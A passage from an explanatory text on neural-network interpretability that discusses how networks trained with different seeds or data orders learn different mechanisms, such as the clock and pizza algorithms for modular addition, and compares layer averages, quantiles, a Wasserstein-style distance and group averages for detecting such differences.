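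Networks trained from different seeds can still differ in other properties. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares how robust networks are to small changes in their inputs, using mathematical guarantees instead of trial attacks. For MNIST networks, the seeds' robustness on one test set had a correlation of at least 0.966 with their robustness on another, so some seeds really were more robust. For a second dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

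Data order alone can affect how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes models fine-tuned to judge whether two objects are the same. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the training images were batched. In two of the best configurations, most of the five seeds did well on three unfamiliar kinds of image, but one or two did much worse on all three.

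#### Two ways to track a sequence of swaps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) give a clearer example in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* They trained language models to follow three or five objects through a sequence of 100 rearrangements and report the order after each one. Each model learned one of two mechanisms, and models sometimes learned different ones even when only the order of their training data differed.

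The *associative* mechanism combines neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Each layer can double the length covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. The *parity-associative* mechanism first computes whether the number of two-object swaps is even or odd. This rules out half of the possible orders, and the model then finds the right one among the rest.

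Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from each layer. Probes for the current order became more accurate with depth in much the same way under both mechanisms, so their accuracy did not distinguish the two. Probes for parity did distinguish them in the same models. They succeeded from fairly early layers in parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in associative models.

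Both kinds of model were almost perfectly accurate on sequences up to about the training length, then failed abruptly. Associative models usually handled longer sequences before failing. A researcher who tested only short sequences, or used only the first probe, could have concluded that the two kinds were equivalent.

These experiments used probes, so we can only infer what an average over units would show. Li and colleagues found heads in the early layers of parity-associative models that attend mainly to rearrangements that change parity, and no such heads in associative models. A measure of that attention should differ between the models, but averaging would dilute the difference. If one head in a layer of twelve scored 0.9 instead of 0.1, the layer average would rise by only 0.07.

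#### The clock and the pizza

The best-known example of a task that networks can perform in two ways is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks represented each number as a point on a circle, and the researchers concluded that the networks then used one of two algorithms.

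In the *clock* algorithm, a network adds the angles of the two points. Its score for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the inputs and w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. In the *pizza* algorithm, it takes the midpoint of the two points instead, and the score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a dial with 12 positions and k = 1, the factor is 1 for 3 + 3 but 0 for 1 + 7, because the midpoint of two opposite points is the center of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy.

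Zhong and colleagues used two averages to tell the algorithms apart automatically. *Distance irrelevance* is the average spread of the correct answers' scores among inputs with the same a − b, divided by their spread over all inputs. It was 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in the two inputs. It was 99.4% for the pizza network and 33.4% for the clock network.

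Averaging can therefore preserve a difference between computations. But these averages run over inputs, not over the units of a layer, and Zhong and colleagues designed them after working out what the difference was. Which algorithm appeared depended mostly on the network's width and how much it used attention, rather than on the seed.

Later work disputes that the algorithms are really distinct. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract procedure despite low-level differences. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analyzed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published and found that related neurons formed the same disc-shaped pattern in both. The networks still differ in measured distance irrelevance, but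 this difference may reflect variations on one algorithm.

#### What a layer average would show

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the first-layer neurons with a formula simple enough to test the question on paper. Before the activation function, a neuron computes approximately

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two inputs and φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. In clock and pizza networks, φ and ψ are usually almost equal. In another design, which receives the two numbers side by side, they are often different, and the activations form a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc.

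Over all pairs of inputs, every such neuron has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever φ and ψ are. Layer averages of the mean or the variance would therefore be identical for the disc and the torus. Now calculate NV instead, with swapping a and b as the transformation. The formula gives

NV = 1 − cos(φ − ψ).

This is 0 for every neuron in an ideal disc network and averages about 1 in a torus network with unrelated φ and ψ. The difference between the networks is therefore clear in the layer average of one measure but completely absent from that of another. These values come from an idealized formula, and nobody appears to have run the experiment.

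### Comparing whole distributions

A simple repair is to report quantiles alongside the mean:

| Layer | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Split | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Outliers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

The median does not separate the uniform layer from the split layer, because the split layer's median is the midpoint between 0 and 1, which is 0.5, the same as the uniform layer's. The 10th and 90th percentiles do separate them, but they miss the five outliers. Quantiles are easy to calculate, but a researcher has to choose them in advance or risk picking the one that happens to show a difference. Extreme quantiles are also unreliable in small layers, where they depend on one or two units.

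Comparing the full distributions avoids that choice. Sort the scores in each layer from lowest to highest, pair them by rank, and average the absolute differences:

D = (|m₍₁₎ − m′₍₁₎| + … + |m₍ₙ₎ − m′₍ₙ₎|) / n.

D is a form of the Wasserstein distance and, like the mean, does not depend on the order of the units. For the uniform and split layers, 50 pairs differ by |0.5 − 0| and 50 by |0.5 − 1|, so D is 0.5 although the means are equal. Between the uniform layer and the layer with outliers, D is (95 × 0.3 + 5 × 5.7)/100 = 0.57.

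Unlike the Anderson–Darling test that Quiroga and colleagues used, D gives the size of a difference in the same units as the scores. But it is almost never zero, even for two runs of the same training method. Suppose each of 100 activations independently scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. The number of ones would vary from run to run, and D between two runs would average about 0.06. A researcher therefore has to compare D between training methods with D between runs that differ only in their seed.

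This takes more runs. One way to test the difference between the two methods is to reassign the runs to them in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. With three runs per method there are 20 assignments. Swapping the two methods doesn't change the size of the difference, so at least two assignments always match the real one, and the p-value cannot be lower than 2/20, or 0.1. With four runs per method there are 70 assignments, and the p-value can be as low as 2/70, or about 0.03.

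Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks this way. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most strongly. They then compared the distributions of these pairs between designs using *maximum mean discrepancy*, another distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. It was only 0.024 between the designs associated with the clock and the pizza, and much larger between either of them and the torus design. Even the smallest difference was statistically significant, as expected with so many neurons.

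### Averaging over groups of related units

Two layers can have identical distributions and still differ in which units have which scores. Suppose in one run, the 50 invariant activations of the split layer respond mainly to the digits 0 to 4 and the other 50 to the digits 5 to 9. In another run, the two groups of digits are swapped. The mean, the quantiles and D would all show perfect agreement.

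Averaging within groups would show the difference. A researcher could group the activations by the digit that activates them most strongly, since digits have the same meaning in every run. The averages for the first five digits would be 0 in one run and 1 in the other. Quiroga and colleagues leave this level, between single activations and whole layers, to future work. They hope for measures that find the groups automatically.

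Averages over smaller groups of units are noisier. If the rule for forming groups depends on the scores being compared, the selection itself will create differences, as can happen when picking the top-scoring share of units.

The main difficulty is finding groups that correspond across runs. This is easy in modular addition. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group neurons by frequency, the number of cycles each completes as an input runs once through all its values. Different networks learn different frequencies, but relabelling the inputs can align them. Multiplying every input by 7 makes a neuron with frequency 17 behave like one with frequency 1, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 modulo 59. Multiplying by 45 does the same for frequency 21. Image classifiers and large language models have no equally natural rule for matching groups.

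Group averages also miss information carried by combinations of activations. Let u be a signal that depends only on the image and v one that depends only on the angle of rotation, with half the variance of u. Two activations equal to u + v and u − v each have an NV of 0.5, but their sum, 2u, is perfectly invariant. The uniform layer could consist of 50 such pairs, and would then provide the next layer with 50 invariant signals, as the split layer does, even though none of its own activations is invariant. Researchers have to analyze a group's activations together to find these signals, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did when they discovered the disc.
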